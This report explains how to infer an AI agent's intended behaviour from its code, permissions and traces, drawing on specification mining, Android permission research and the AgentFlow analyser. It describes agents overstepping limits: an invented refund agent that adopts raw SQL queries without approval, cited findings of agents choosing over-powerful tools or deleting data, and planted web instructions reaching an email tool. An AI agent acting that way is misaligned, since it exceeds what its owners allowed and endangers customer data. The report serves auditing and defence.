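# Inferring an AI agent's intended behavior from its architecture, tools and dependencies

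## What an agent can do, may do, does and is meant to do

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, usually in a loop. Tools are functions or services that the model can call, for example to send an email or query a database. A behavioral specification for an agent states, precisely enough to check, what the agent should, may and must not do. Testers need one to tell a failure from a success, and security staff need one to decide which actions to block. If nobody has written a specification, they can try to infer one from the agent's code, its tools, the data it can access and the records of its past runs. Software engineers have long done this for ordinary programs, a practice called specification mining. It is difficult for agents because most of this material is evidence of what an agent can do, while a specification describes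 what somebody wants it to do.

### What an agent consists of

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Claude's developer, Anthropic, divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. The model is the trained network that reads and produces text. Anthropic uses "harness" to mean the instructions and guardrails that the model operates under. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses the word more broadly, for all the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps state between steps and affects things outside itself. The broader sense is more useful here because it includes the agent's memory. The environment determines which files, websites and systems the agent can reach. The systems around the agent set its permissions. For example, a database account may let it read tables but not delete them.

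Stripped down, the program that ties these parts together is short:

```
history = user_request
while not finished:
    action  = model(instructions + tool_definitions + history)
    result  = run(action)
    history = history + action + result
```

Nearly everything specific to the agent's job comes from the text sent to the model. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) measured this text for five coding agents, which write and run software, by intercepting the first request that each of 1,886 releases sent to its model. In the latest Claude Code release, the definitions of 20 tools filled 57,346 of the request's 74,078 characters. (A tool definition gives the tool's name, a description in plain language and the form its arguments must take.) The user's prompt made up less than 0.1% of the request in all five agents, although the test prompt was only 21 characters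 long and a real one would take up a larger share. Some tool descriptions also contain rules of conduct. One description in Claude Code is longer than all the agent's other instruction text, and it restricts the tool to cases where a user explicitly asks for several agents to work together. The harness assembles all this text at run time from several sources, so someone who reads only the source code may miss part of what the model receives.

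### What a specification would have to contain

Suppose a shop runs an agent that handles refund requests. A list of the actions it may take is the start of a specification and leaves most of the work undone. The specification also needs limits on arguments, an argument being a value that the agent passes to a tool, like the amount of a refund or the address on an email. Then there is order. *Soteria* (2026), a system for checking agents' plans against formal rules, gives the case of an agent that must look up a reservation before cancelling it. In slightly simplified notation:

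∀ c₁ = Cancel(x) ∃ c₂ = Get(x′) : c₂ ≺ c₁ and x = x′

For every cancellation c₁ of a reservation x, there is an earlier (≺) lookup c₂ of the same reservation. Without the requirement that the reservations match, an agent that looked up one reservation and cancelled another would pass.

Rules that depend on conditions need slightly more notation. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) builds rules from small checkable statements, such as how many times the agent has called a tool or what number it has put in an argument. A contract pairs an assumption about the agent's surroundings, φ_A, with a guarantee about the agent's own conduct, φ_G. A run satisfies the contract when φ_A → φ_G holds, so it violates the contract only if the assumption is true and the guarantee is false. One of the paper's examples is a $50 refund that the agent proposes after an approval.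 The rules in *MENTOR* (2026) can prohibit actions and also require certain steps before a run ends. Such a rule might require the refund agent to email the customer before it closes a case.

An agent's purpose is hard to express fully as a set of conditions. *SkillScope* (2026), a study of the packaged instructions known as skills, points out that the same action can be legitimate under one task and excessive under another. Deleting a customer's record is right if the customer asked for erasure, but not if they only asked where a parcel is. A condition such as "delete only after an erasure request" captures part of this distinction, but a purpose also covers cases for which nobody thought to write a condition.

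Even intentions stated in plain language are hard to convert into checkable rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports a benchmark on which language models translated plain language into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. This is a single benchmark, and newer models may well do better on it.

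### Four sets, and a refund agent with six operations

An agent's *capabilities* are the actions that its code and tools make possible. Its *permissions* are the actions that the surrounding system allows. Its *observed actions* are those that appear in its traces, which record the steps and tool calls of each run. Its *intended actions* are those that the people responsible for it want it to take when the occasion arises. Observed actions are always a subset of capabilities and, if enforcement works, of permissions. Intended actions need not be a subset of any of the other three, since they can exclude actions the agent takes daily and include actions it has never taken or has no tool for.

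The shop's agent, an invented example, has code that can call six operations. The managers intend it to use four: reading orders, issuing refunds, sending email and, in the rare case that a customer asks for erasure, deleting that customer. The agent's account allows every operation except exporting customer lists. In a thousand traces, the agent uses four operations, including `run_sql`, which sends a raw query to the database. It began using `run_sql` without anyone's approval, because `read_order` returns only the last 90 days of orders and customers write in about older ones.

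| Operation | Code can reach it | Account permits it | In 1,000 traces | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_order` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `issue_refund` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `send_email` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `delete_customer` | yes | yes | no | yes |
| `run_sql` | yes | yes | yes | no |
| `export_customers` | yes | no | no | no |

Precision and recall measure how well an inferred specification matches the intended one. If S is the inferred set and I the intended set, precision is |S ∩ I| / |S|, the share of inferred items that are intended, and recall is |S ∩ I| / |I|, the share of intended items that the inference found. A specification that copies the code's six operations has a precision of 4/6, or 67%, and a recall of 4/4. Analysts call this an over-approximation because it includes everything that could happen, even things that never do. Copying the permissions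 instead raises precision to 4/5. A specification taken from the traces scores 3/4 on both measures because it includes `run_sql` and lacks `delete_customer`.

The mistakes differ in ways the scores don't show. The list taken from the code would allow an export of the whole customer base. The list taken from the traces would refuse a legitimate erasure request and turn a workaround into a rule. Even the permissions are looser than they look. Blocking `export_customers` by name does little if `run_sql` is allowed, because a raw query can read every customer's record.

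Collecting more traces corrects only one of these errors, the omission of erasure. If one request in 5,000 asks for erasure, the chance that a thousand independent requests include none is (1 − 1/5,000)^1,000, or about 82%, and it takes roughly 15,000 traces to have a 95% chance of seeing one. More traces make the inclusion of `run_sql` look better founded, because the workaround keeps appearing. Agents seem prone to such workarounds. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. *Back to the Future*, a post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that agents with broad access may use unexpected tools or data and delete entire datasets. How often an agent does something is therefore weak evidence that anyone approves of it, and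 theorists have proved more generally that behavior alone does not determine the goals behind it. Combining code and traces doesn't help either, because keeping only the operations found in both reproduces the trace list, while keeping all the operations found in either reproduces the code list.

Suppose there is also a rule, known only to a manager, that no refund may exceed $200. The `issue_refund` function accepts any positive number, so the limit does not appear in the code. If the largest refund on record is $140, because the shop sells little that costs more, the records are compatible with a limit of $140, $200, $5,000 or none at all. Longer records would not help, since an agent that has no information about the limit will exceed it as soon as a customer with a good case asks for $250. The precision and recall above do not reflect the missing limit, because they count only the names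 of operations. If the limit is counted as a fifth item to recover, recall falls to 4/5 for the code and 3/5 for the traces.

Some of an agent's real limits are in its instructions, some are in other documents, and some, like the shop manager's $200 limit, aren't in any file. In Anthropic's example of an agent that files travel expenses, the harness might include an instruction to flag anything over $100, which an analyst with access to the instructions could read. The agent discovers that it doesn't have the nightly cap on hotel charges only when the expense system flags a charge. It then asks whether to fetch the policy from the company's shared drive, and an analyst would need the same document.

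### Why least privilege needs a known job

Security engineers usually address the gap between what a program can do and what it should do with the principle of least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". (The paper's glossary reserves "capability" for an unforgeable ticket that proves a right of access, which differs from the sense used above.) The main purpose is to limit the damage from accidents and errors, but the principle also leaves fewer programs to audit when a question of misuse comes up. Under this principle, the refund agent would lose `run_sql` and `export_customers` but keep `delete_customer`.

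It does so only because the managers' intentions were given at the start. The principle of least privilege turns knowledge of a job into a list of privileges, but someone has to supply that knowledge. This is tolerable for phone apps. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, note that an Android app generally serves a single purpose, so its developer can choose permissions in advance and an outsider can read the code to see whether the app needs them. They contrast this with a browser agent whose user asks it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent then needs only to open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but nobody could have known that before the user typed the request. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the privileges the agent needs change again. Booth,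 Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft, ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

One response is to set privileges task by task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for an agent to hold only the privileges its current task needs, with the scope changing as the task does. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that enterprises settled for permissions by role because no one could reset a person's access for every task, and that agents remove this obstacle because their tasks arrive as machine-readable text. That is plausible for tasks as specific as the GitLab comment, but "Sort out this customer's complaint"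 is also machine-readable and doesn't specify whether the agent may delete anything. Setting privileges this way also requires detailed knowledge of what the task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which someone must set the minimum: which tools the agent sees, whether the present step requires the tool, which arguments it passes, how much data comes back, and how much authority a sub-agent receives.

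Even when a task is fully known, there may be no single least set of permissions for it. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, generated tasks from the authorization tables that Microsoft and Google publish and found every minimal set of permissions sufficient for each task. For 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, a programming interface to Microsoft's services, and 3.2% of tasks built from Google's resources, there were several such sets and none contained another. To read project metadata in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, an agent can hold either a permission that covers 286 methods, some of which write data, in 10 services, or a read-only one that covers 565 methods in 27. Which permission grants less depends on whether one worries more about altered or exposed data, which again depends on what somebody wants. The tasks came from tables and not from working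 agents, so the percentages do not show how often the problem arises in practice.

### One agent's code, many possible programs

In an ordinary program, the job leaves marks in the code. A conventional refund script would contain a line such as this:

```
if amount <= 200 and days_since_purchase <= 30: issue_refund(amount)
```

An analyst who read that line would learn both limits, but the agent's loop has no such line. If the agent's instructions change from refunding damaged goods within 30 days to offering store credit, it behaves as a different program even though the code is unchanged. Text that arrives during the run, such as a customer's email or the description of a newly added tool, can have the same effect. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a security policy normally comes from a developer or from analysis of the code, and argue that agents undermine both sources. There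 may be no developer's intention beyond the user's request, and there is "no fixed program to analyze", since the agent in effect writes many programs as it runs. Their point about the missing program applies to both a general browser agent and the refund agent, but their point about missing intentions fits the browser agent better, because the refund agent's owners have a definite job in mind.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and it shall be given* that a single finite transformer (the type of network behind most language models) can compute any computable function if given the right prompt. For each function, one finite prompt works for every input. The prompt encodes a program for a simple machine with two tapes, and the transformer executes it, writing out its steps so that it can recover the machine's state at any point. Only the prompt differs from one function to the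 next, so inspecting the transformer alone cannot reveal which function the system will compute. The fixed parts of such a system therefore need not determine its program. The theorem does not predict what any commercial model will do with a given prompt, because the proof uses a network constructed with exact arithmetic, not a trained model.

Agents also behave differently across repeated runs on identical text, though less than one might expect. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models from 2024 and 2025 ten times each on 19 tasks with simulated tools. The order of tool calls was similar from run to run, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical. The arguments were less similar, scoring 0.69, and 0.52 on deliberately vague requests. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found averages of 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences on identical inputs,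 depending on the model, over 8,000 runs. Much of the variation in arguments in Yagubyan's tests was harmless, such as a differently worded search or a date in another format. It still makes limits on arguments harder to infer from traces, because harmless and forbidden variation can look alike.

The instructions are the natural place to look for what the code lacks, but they change, and developers often don't explain why. Paixão and colleagues found that the instruction text or the tools changed in 29% of the steps from one release to the next. For the four open-source agents, they traced such changes to 496 pull requests and stand-alone commits, only 48% of which gave a direct reason for changing what the model receives.

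The code sets an outer limit on what the agent can do. No text can make the refund agent call a tool that its harness does not offer, although a tool as general as `run_sql` still allows a wide range of actions. A check inside a tool also constrains the agent, whatever the model has read. If the shop's programmers had written the $200 limit into `issue_refund`, it would apply to every refund issued through that function, and an analyst could find it there. How much of an agent's job an analyst can recover from its code therefore depends on how much of that job the developers wrote as ordinary code rather than as text.

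## Rules mined from ordinary programs and phone apps

Intended behavior is easier to infer for ordinary programs than for AI agents, because developers have written nearly all of the program's job as code. But an analyst who copies rules from code also copies its mistakes. If a manager wanted a refund limit of $200 and the programmer typed 300, the analyst would infer a limit of $300. Early work on specification mining therefore compared many runs, or many pieces of code, in the hope that mistakes would stand out from normal practice.

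### Learning the order of calls from recorded runs

Verification tools can search every path through a program for violations of a rule, but someone has to write the rule first, and programmers seldom do. In *Mining Specifications*, Ammons, Bodík and Larus (2002) tried to learn such rules by watching programs run. Their main example is a server that uses sockets, the operating system's endpoints for network connections. The server must create a socket, bind it to an address, listen, accept each incoming connection, exchange data and close whatever it opened. The sample program has a bug, an exit that skips the last step. Few runs take that exit, so most traces show the correct order, and a verifier can then use that order to find the faulty path.

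The miner records each call with its arguments and results. It links calls that create or change an object to later calls that depend on it, using a list that an expert draws up once for each interface. Around every call of a chosen type, such as `accept`, it cuts out a small group of linked calls and replaces the specific values with standard names, so that connections 8 and 10 both become `y`. A learning algorithm turns these groups into an automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows. Each arrow stands for a call and has a weight that reflects how often the runs follow it. The algorithm merges states that tend to lead to the same short sequences, so the automaton also accepts some sequences that never occurred in the traces. Finally, the miner deletes the arrows that runs rarely follow. For sockets, the result is roughly this, where `*` means any number of repetitions:

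```
x = socket(); bind(x); listen(x);
[ y = accept(x); (read(y) or write(y))*; close(y) ]*
close(x)
```

This covers both the order of the calls and whether their arguments match, as does the rule about looking up a reservation before cancelling it. Researchers have since learned similar automata from agents' traces.

Deleting the rare arrows makes sense only if rare behavior is usually wrong. The project's web page, *Specification Mining*, states the assumption as "Common behavior is correct behavior". Ammons and colleagues needed an assumption like this to make the mining problem well defined. Let I be all possible traces of an interface, C the correct ones and T the traces on record, with no labels to show which are correct. An ideal miner would use T to find an automaton that generates exactly C. But if T may contain faulty runs, it is compatible with every possible C and gives no basis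 for choosing between them. Ammons and colleagues therefore assumed a probability distribution that makes correct traces likely and incorrect ones unlikely, and redefined the miner's task as approximating that distribution. (Even this is too hard to do efficiently in general, so their learning algorithm doesn't guarantee accuracy.) The result describes frequent behavior, so it is a specification only to the extent that correct runs are common.

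The researchers tested the miner on programs for X11, a windowing system. The X11 manual has a rule for copying and pasting that a program taking ownership of the user's selection must pass along a timestamp from the event that prompted it. The miner did not find this rule when it trained on all the programs' traces together, because several of the traces broke it. The researchers then went through 16 programs one at a time with an expert. They mined a specification from the first program and checked the next program's trace against it. They added traces that passed to the training set, and the expert examined those that failed.

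Four traces passed and eleven failed. Six failed because the specification mined so far was too narrow, two because the programs had bugs, and three because the programs had a legitimate reason to depart from the rule: they used the selection mechanism for their own communication protocol. The final automaton had six states and nine arrows and closely matched the manual. The expert could identify the two bugs because the manual described the intended behavior independently of the traces, although it omitted the exception that the three legitimate programs relied on.

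### Code as evidence of what programmers believe

Engler, Chen and colleagues (2001), in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, analyzed source code, so they could examine paths that no test had exercised. They treated the code as evidence of its programmers' beliefs. Some beliefs follow directly from a line of code. A programmer who reads data through a pointer (a variable that holds a memory address) must believe that the pointer is not null, or empty. One Linux driver checked whether the pointer `card` was null and, if it was, printed an error message that read data through `card`. The two lines contradict each other, so one must be wrong, and a tool can report this without any other information about `card`. In one version of Linux, checks for contradictory or redundant beliefs about null pointers found 205 bugs and raised 40 false alarms.

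Other patterns might be coincidences. If one function call follows another, the programmer may believe that the two belong together, or they may just happen to be neighbors. For these cases, the tool assumes that every candidate rule is true, counts how often the code obeys it and ranks the violations by a score:

z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of places where the rule applies, e is the number that follow it, and p₀ is the fraction expected to follow it, usually 0.9. A rule followed in 999 of 1,000 places scores 10.4, compared with 3.0 for 99 of 100 and 0 for 9 of 10. A single exception in 1,000 places is probably a bug, but a single exception in 10 may mean that there is no rule. A person reads the list from the top and stops when false alarms become too frequent. Using this ranking, Engler and colleagues found 154 places in another version of Linux where code used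 a function's result without checking that the function had succeeded, with 16 false alarms.

The person reading the list has to discard false alarms and also work out which of two conflicting pieces of code is wrong. In one case, the tool flagged correct code. A Linux function signalled failure by returning an invalid address instead of null, and the flagged code handled this properly with a special check. The tool reported it because another piece of code checked for null instead. The researchers had to work out that this other code had the real bug, which would corrupt memory whenever the function failed.

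### When the common practice is wrong

Both methods assume that most code is right. "Programmers are usually right," Engler and colleagues write, and that was a reasonable assumption for Linux, which had hundreds or thousands of developers. The assumption is safest when the pieces of code are independent, since programmers who work separately seldom make the same mistake. It is less safe when programmers copy code. Engler and colleagues found that copying and pasting had spread one locking error across five device drivers and another error across twenty places.

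Suppose 25 functions use some interface and 20 of them are copies of one faulty original. A tool that infers rules from common practice would find the faulty version in 80% of the functions and report the five correct ones as deviations. Looking for contradictions is less vulnerable to copied errors. The error that appeared in twenty places was using a pointer just before checking whether it was null, and each copy contradicts itself regardless of how many others there are.

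A practice can also outlive its purpose. In a commercial system that Engler and colleagues examined, four places checked whether a routine called `GetFrame` had failed, although it could not fail. An early version could fail, and programmers kept copying its checks after the routine changed, so the code reflected a past intention. More generally, Gabel and Su (2012) observe in *Testing Mined Specifications* that "false" specifications are a common problem for mining tools, because generalizing from examples is not sound inference.

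An agent's traces are likely to be less independent of each other than Linux code written by different people, because the same model produces them all with the same instructions. A habit like the refund agent's use of `run_sql` may not look odd, because no second author does the task differently.

### What Android apps ask for and what their code needs

Phone apps gave researchers more to compare, because an Android app has code, a list of permissions that its developer requests and a description in the app store. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) compares the code with the requested permissions. Its tool, Stowaway, uses static analysis to find the calls in an app's code that reach protected parts of the phone, and works out which permissions those calls require. It then subtracts these from the permissions the app requests, and any left over are excess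 privileges. Researchers have since proposed permission lists like Android's for the tool servers that agents use.

Most of the work was finding out which call needs which permission. Android's documentation specified this for only 78 methods. Felt and colleagues modified Android to log its permission checks, ran automatically generated tests against 85% of the programming interface, and found 1,259 methods that check permissions.

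Stowaway reported 42 unnecessary permissions in an initial test on 40 randomly chosen apps. A manual review found that 39 were truly unnecessary, a false-alarm rate of 7%. Stowaway then flagged 323 of the other 900 apps, or 35.8%, as over-privileged. Some apps use reflection, which means they choose which method to call only as they run, and this can hide calls from static analysis. Among the 795 apps where reflection caused no difficulty, the rate was 32.7%, or about 30% after allowing for false alarms.

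Of the over-privileged apps in this group, 56% had one unnecessary permission and 94% had four or fewer. Many of the errors were innocent: developers confused permissions with similar names, copied bad advice from message boards or left in permissions they had needed for testing. Of the apps that requested the camera permission without needing it, 81% opened the phone's own camera app, which already had that permission. Felt and colleagues concluded that developers were trying to follow least privilege and sometimes failing. A declared permission list is therefore useful but imperfect evidence of what a developer thinks the app needs.

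However, Stowaway determines which permissions an app needs entirely from its code. If a wallpaper app uploads the user's address book, its code needs permission to read contacts, so Stowaway would not flag the permission. To identify the problem, an analyst needs some account of what a wallpaper app is for.

### Comparing apps with their store descriptions

*WHYPER* (Pandita, Xiao and colleagues, 2013) searches an app's store description for a sentence that explains why the app wants a given permission. Searching for keywords works badly. "Contact me if there is a bad translation" contains the word "contact" but has nothing to do with the address book, while an offer to share yoga exercises with friends by email does involve the address book but never mentions contacts. WHYPER instead breaks each sentence into actions and their objects, and compares these with a map of what the permission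 protects, derived from Android's documentation. In that map, contacts include email addresses, which can be used to send an email, so the yoga sentence counts as a reason to read contacts.

Three of the researchers labelled 9,953 sentences from 581 app descriptions, marking those that explained a need for the address book, calendar or microphone. At least two of them read each sentence. Against these labels, WHYPER averaged 82.8% precision and 81.5% recall. Its precision was about 42 percentage points higher than that of a keyword search, with almost the same recall. Some of its mistakes came from missing background information. For example, it missed an app that asked users to blow into the microphone to put out a virtual candle, because nothing in Android's documentation connects blowing with recording.

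These scores measure agreement with human readers about what a sentence implies, not whether the description is true, and Pandita and colleagues say that WHYPER is not meant to detect lies. The three permissions also suit the method, because they protect things that users understand and developers tend to mention. Pandita and colleagues expected WHYPER to do poorly on internet access, which nearly every app uses and few descriptions explain.

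*Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions* (Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues, 2014) presents CHABADA, a prototype that compares each app's behavior with that of apps with similar descriptions. CHABADA sorted 22,521 Android apps into 32 clusters by the topics of their descriptions, such as travel, music or weather. It used Felt and colleagues' map from calls to permissions to learn which sensitive calls were normal in each cluster, then ranked the apps by how far they departed from that norm. The travel cluster included a guide to London restaurants. Using the phone's location is normal in that cluster, but this app also read the user's account list, phone number and device identifier, and it sent such data to an advertising service that its description did not mention.

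The researchers inspected the five most unusual apps in each cluster, 160 in all. They judged 42 (26%) to be malicious, 20 (13%) dubious and the other 98 harmless. SoundCloud, for instance, stood out because it records audio, which few apps in its cluster do, but its description explains this. In a separate test, CHABADA flagged 56% of the malicious apps, none of which it had been trained on, and 16% of the benign ones. At those rates, if 1% of the apps in a store were malicious, only about 3 in every 100 flagged apps would be malicious. That may be good enough to decide which apps a person should look at first, but it would be a poor basis for blocking apps automatically.

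CHABADA also shows that a mined norm can be bad. Many apps in its cluster about money contained advertising libraries that collected sensitive data. CHABADA flagged two poker apps as anomalies because they did not collect such data. Gorla and colleagues acknowledge that the method can measure whether behavior is common but not whether it is good.

### Tests written from existing code

The same difficulty arises when someone writes tests for a program by observing what it does. Felt and colleagues compared their test results with Android's documentation and found disagreements for 6 of the 78 documented methods. The tests showed which permissions Android actually checked, but not whether the code or the documentation was wrong. If the documentation was right, some of the discrepancies may have been security holes.

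A language model that writes tests or specifications from code can use more than call counts. It can also read names and comments and draw on general knowledge of how similar programs work. Engler and colleagues made limited use of the same kind of evidence, which they called latent specifications. For example, they gave extra weight to pairs of functions with "lock" and "unlock" in their names. Such evidence can show what a programmer intended even when the code doesn't do it.

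Suppose a function named `refund_within_30_days` mistakenly accepts purchases up to 31 days old. A model that relies on the name would write a test that checks for a refusal on day 31, which would fail and expose the bug. A model that relies on the function's body would write a test that checks for a refund on day 31, which would pass. If the developer then keeps only the passing tests, a common-sense way to filter out a model's errors, they lose the test that exposes the bug and keep one that would fail if someone fixed it.

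Test pass rates and code coverage are therefore weak evidence that a model has recovered the intended behavior. A fair evaluation has to include programs with known faults and a statement of correct behavior that the model did not see. A more capable model should be better at detecting when a name conflicts with a line of code. But if the function were called `refund`, and no comment or document mentioned 30 days, the model would have nothing to compare the 31 with.

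## AgentFlow: recovering an agent's structure from its source code

An agent's source code usually shows which model the agent uses, which tools it can call, which other agents it can pass work to and which actions need approval, though it may have no line as informative as `if amount <= 200`. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou et al., 2026) presents a tool that recovers this structure through static analysis. The tool works on programs that developers build with agent frameworks, which are libraries that supply the basic loop and standard ways to attach tools, instructions and memory. It does not cover finished products such as Claude Code, or agents from low-code platforms.

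### From framework code to a graph

Stowaway could identify the permissions an Android app needed by finding calls to protected methods. But agent programs often contain no direct call from the agent to its tools. The developer writes something like `tools=[send_email]` when creating the agent, and the framework runs `send_email` later if the model generates a call to it. An ordinary analyzer can't detect that this list lets a language model send email.

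Wang and colleagues therefore wrote rules for what 143 such constructs mean in five frameworks: 48 in the OpenAI Agents SDK, 31 in Semantic Kernel, 27 in LangChain and LangGraph, 22 in LlamaIndex and 15 in CrewAI. Some constructs do several things. LangGraph's `Command`, for instance, can update shared data and choose the next step.

Their main example is a small program with two agents. In outline:

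```
ops      = Agent("OpsAgent", tools=[send_email])   # email always needs approval
research = Agent("ResearchAgent", tools=[web_search], handoffs=[ops])
run(research, user_request, session=shared_memory)
```

The user asks the program to search for recent updates and notify Alice. ResearchAgent can search the web but has no email tool, so it would have to hand the task to OpsAgent to notify her.

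AgentFlow first identifies the constructs it has rules for. It then resolves references, because a name in a tool list may point to an object defined elsewhere in the program. In this case, it traces `send_email` to a tool server, where it also finds the setting that requires approval. It records the results as short facts, such as `Transfer(ResearchAgent, OpsAgent)` for the possible handover and `Call(OpsAgent, SendEmail)` for the possible tool call. It then builds a graph from these facts, starting with the connections within each agent and then adding those between agents.

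The nodes of the graph are agents, prompts, models, capabilities (tools, tool servers and skills), memory and control policies. A control policy is anything that can block or redirect an action, such as an approval step. Component edges connect an agent to its parts. Control-flow edges show what can run next, and data-flow edges show where information can travel. AgentFlow writes each possible transfer of control as a triple (a, g, t), in which agent a can pass control to a target t, subject to a policy g. The symbol ⊥ means that no policy applies. The example contains three transfers:

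```
(ResearchAgent, ⊥,        web_search)
(ResearchAgent, ⊥,        OpsAgent)
(OpsAgent,      approval, send_email)
```

The program can therefore send email, and in the recovered graph the only route to the email tool goes through OpsAgent and then the approval step. Unlike a list of tools, the data-flow edges show that text from a web page can enter ResearchAgent's context, pass to OpsAgent in the handover or through the shared memory, and end up in an email. This matters to a security reviewer because an attacker may have planted instructions on the page.

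The graph does not show whether or when the program should send an email. It includes both agents' instructions as nodes, but AgentFlow does not interpret their text. The graph would be the same whether OpsAgent's instructions prohibited writing to anyone outside the company or required emailing every customer each Monday. Static analysis also cannot predict whether ResearchAgent will hand over, since the model decides that during the run. Wang and colleagues therefore over-approximate, so the graph includes every transfer that the program's structure allows.

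The approval setting is the best evidence of intent in the example, because it suggests that someone thought sending email was risky enough to justify interrupting the program. However, the setting does not show who gives the approval or on what grounds they should refuse it, and a developer may have copied it from sample code.

### How much AgentFlow finds

Wang and colleagues collected 5,399 Python projects from GitHub, 3,823 of which use LangChain or LangGraph. To compare AgentFlow with two earlier tools, they sampled 60 projects, 20 from each of the three frameworks that all the tools support.

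| Tool | Projects analyzed | Median nodes | Median edges | Data-flow edges in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | 59 of 60 | 17 | 28 | 1,222 |
| Agent-Wiz | 60 of 60 | 4 | 0 | none |
| Agentic Radar | 31 of 60 | 2.5 | 2 | none |

The earlier tools mainly read workflows explicitly defined in the code, and neither models data flow. The comparison shows that AgentFlow recovers more than they do, but does not by itself establish that what it recovers is correct. The absolute numbers also depend on the sample and on what one counts. Over the whole corpus, for example, AgentFlow's median graph has 208 nodes and 206 edges.

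Using the graph to look for risks is a better test of accuracy. AgentFlow reports a risk when text from a prompt can reach an agent, the agent can call a sensitive tool, and the agent's context can influence the arguments of that call. Sensitive tools include any that send data out, access files, query databases or run commands. AgentFlow found 4,357 such paths in 238 projects (4.4% of the corpus). These conditions don't exclude paths with an approval step, so a program like the email example could appear in the results.

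The share of projects with a reported path ranges from about 1% for CrewAI to 18% for LlamaIndex. The difference might come from how developers use the frameworks or from how well AgentFlow's rules cover each one.

Two of the researchers checked 100 of the reports by hand and judged 73 to be correct. The graph's path from prompt to tool was correct in 98 of the reports, including 25 of the 27 false alarms. In those 25, AgentFlow was wrong about what the tool could do. Thirteen of the tools accessed local files without writing or deleting anything, seven made read-only database queries, and five were restricted calculators that could not run arbitrary code.

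The 73% precision depends on whether an auditor worries more about altered data or exposed data, a choice that also arose with the BigQuery permissions. The researchers did not count 20 reports of tools that could only read files or databases. An auditor more worried about exposed data might accept those reports too, which would raise the precision to 93%.

### Why the audit gives no overall recall

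The researchers also inspected 100 agents that had sensitive tools but that AgentFlow had not reported, and found a risk in 9 of them. Combining the two samples into a recall of 73/(73 + 9), or 89%, would be valid only if the groups behind the samples were the same size.

Suppose AgentFlow had reported 1,000 agents, 730 of them correctly. If another 1,000 agents with sensitive tools went unreported, a miss rate of 9% would mean 90 missed risks and a recall of 730/820, which is indeed 89%. With 10,000 unreported agents, there would be 900 missed risks and the recall would be 730/1,630, or 45%. Estimating recall therefore requires the size of the unreported group and a common unit for the two samples, and the audit provides neither. The first sample consists of reports, which average 18 per affected project, while the second consists of agents. With only 9 misses in a sample of 100, the true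 miss rate could also plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 16%.

*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) tests its own analyzer on 22 code samples with 42 known vulnerabilities, which makes recall easy to calculate. The analyzer found 40 of them and raised 6 false alarms, for a recall of 95% and a precision of 87%. The same team built this small benchmark, so the figures are weak evidence of recall on GitHub projects at large. More usefully for this report, ten of the 42 vulnerabilities were in tool-server configuration files, which an analysis of the program's code alone would not cover. Such a file can determine, for example, which folders an agent's file tool can open.

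### Tools that the analysis cannot see

The nine missed risks mostly came from code that did not follow a framework's usual patterns. One cause was dynamic tool binding, in which the program decides which tools to attach only when it runs. An invented version for the refund agent might look like this:

```
names = read_config("tools.yaml")
agent = Agent("Refunds", tools=[load_tool(n) for n in names])
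```

An analyst can tell from these lines that the agent has tools, but not which ones. Custom wrappers were another cause. If the shop's programmers wrote a function called `ops_shell` that eventually runs commands on the server, an analyzer that recognizes only the standard ways of running commands may treat it as harmless. Analyses that derive cloud permissions from an application's code miss some calls for similar reasons.

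Tool servers raise the same problem even when the code looks simple. In the email example, the code contains a label, "send_email", and the server's address. A server can offer several tools and change them later without any change to the agent's program. The label is also only the developer's name for what the server does, and a tool's description does not always match its code.

These gaps weaken the claim that source code yields an outer limit on what an agent can do. AgentFlow's graph can include transfers that never happen, but it can also lack tools that the agent has, so it is not a pure over-approximation. For a specification, missing tools are the more dangerous error if a reader assumes that anything absent from the graph is impossible.

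AgentFlow's graph also omits what happens inside a tool, so it would miss a $200 limit in the code of `issue_refund`. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) presents AgentSecGraph, an analyzer that examines the code around each sensitive operation. Cui gives the example of three tools that contain the same instruction to run a command. In the first, the agent's input reaches the command. In the second, the program overwrites the input with a fixed value, so the agent has no influence. In the third, the input has to pass an allowlist, a list of permitted values. An analyst who looked only for the instruction would treat all three alike and miss the allowlist, which is a ready-made rule about arguments and belongs in a specification.

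Such rules are hard to find automatically. Cui's analyzer found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 projects. It linked 41% of them to an input that might influence them and found a possible check, such as an allowlist or a restriction on file paths, for 13%. For calls to external tools, which matter most for agents, these shares were only 11% and 1.4%. The analyzer may have missed checks on the remaining operations, because it mostly examines code near each operation and has trouble with tools that a program registers as it runs. The checks it did find may be inadequate. It recovered no explicit evidence of privileges for any operation, which is unsurprising because an agent's permissions often depend on accounts and settings outside the code.

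### Bills of materials for agents

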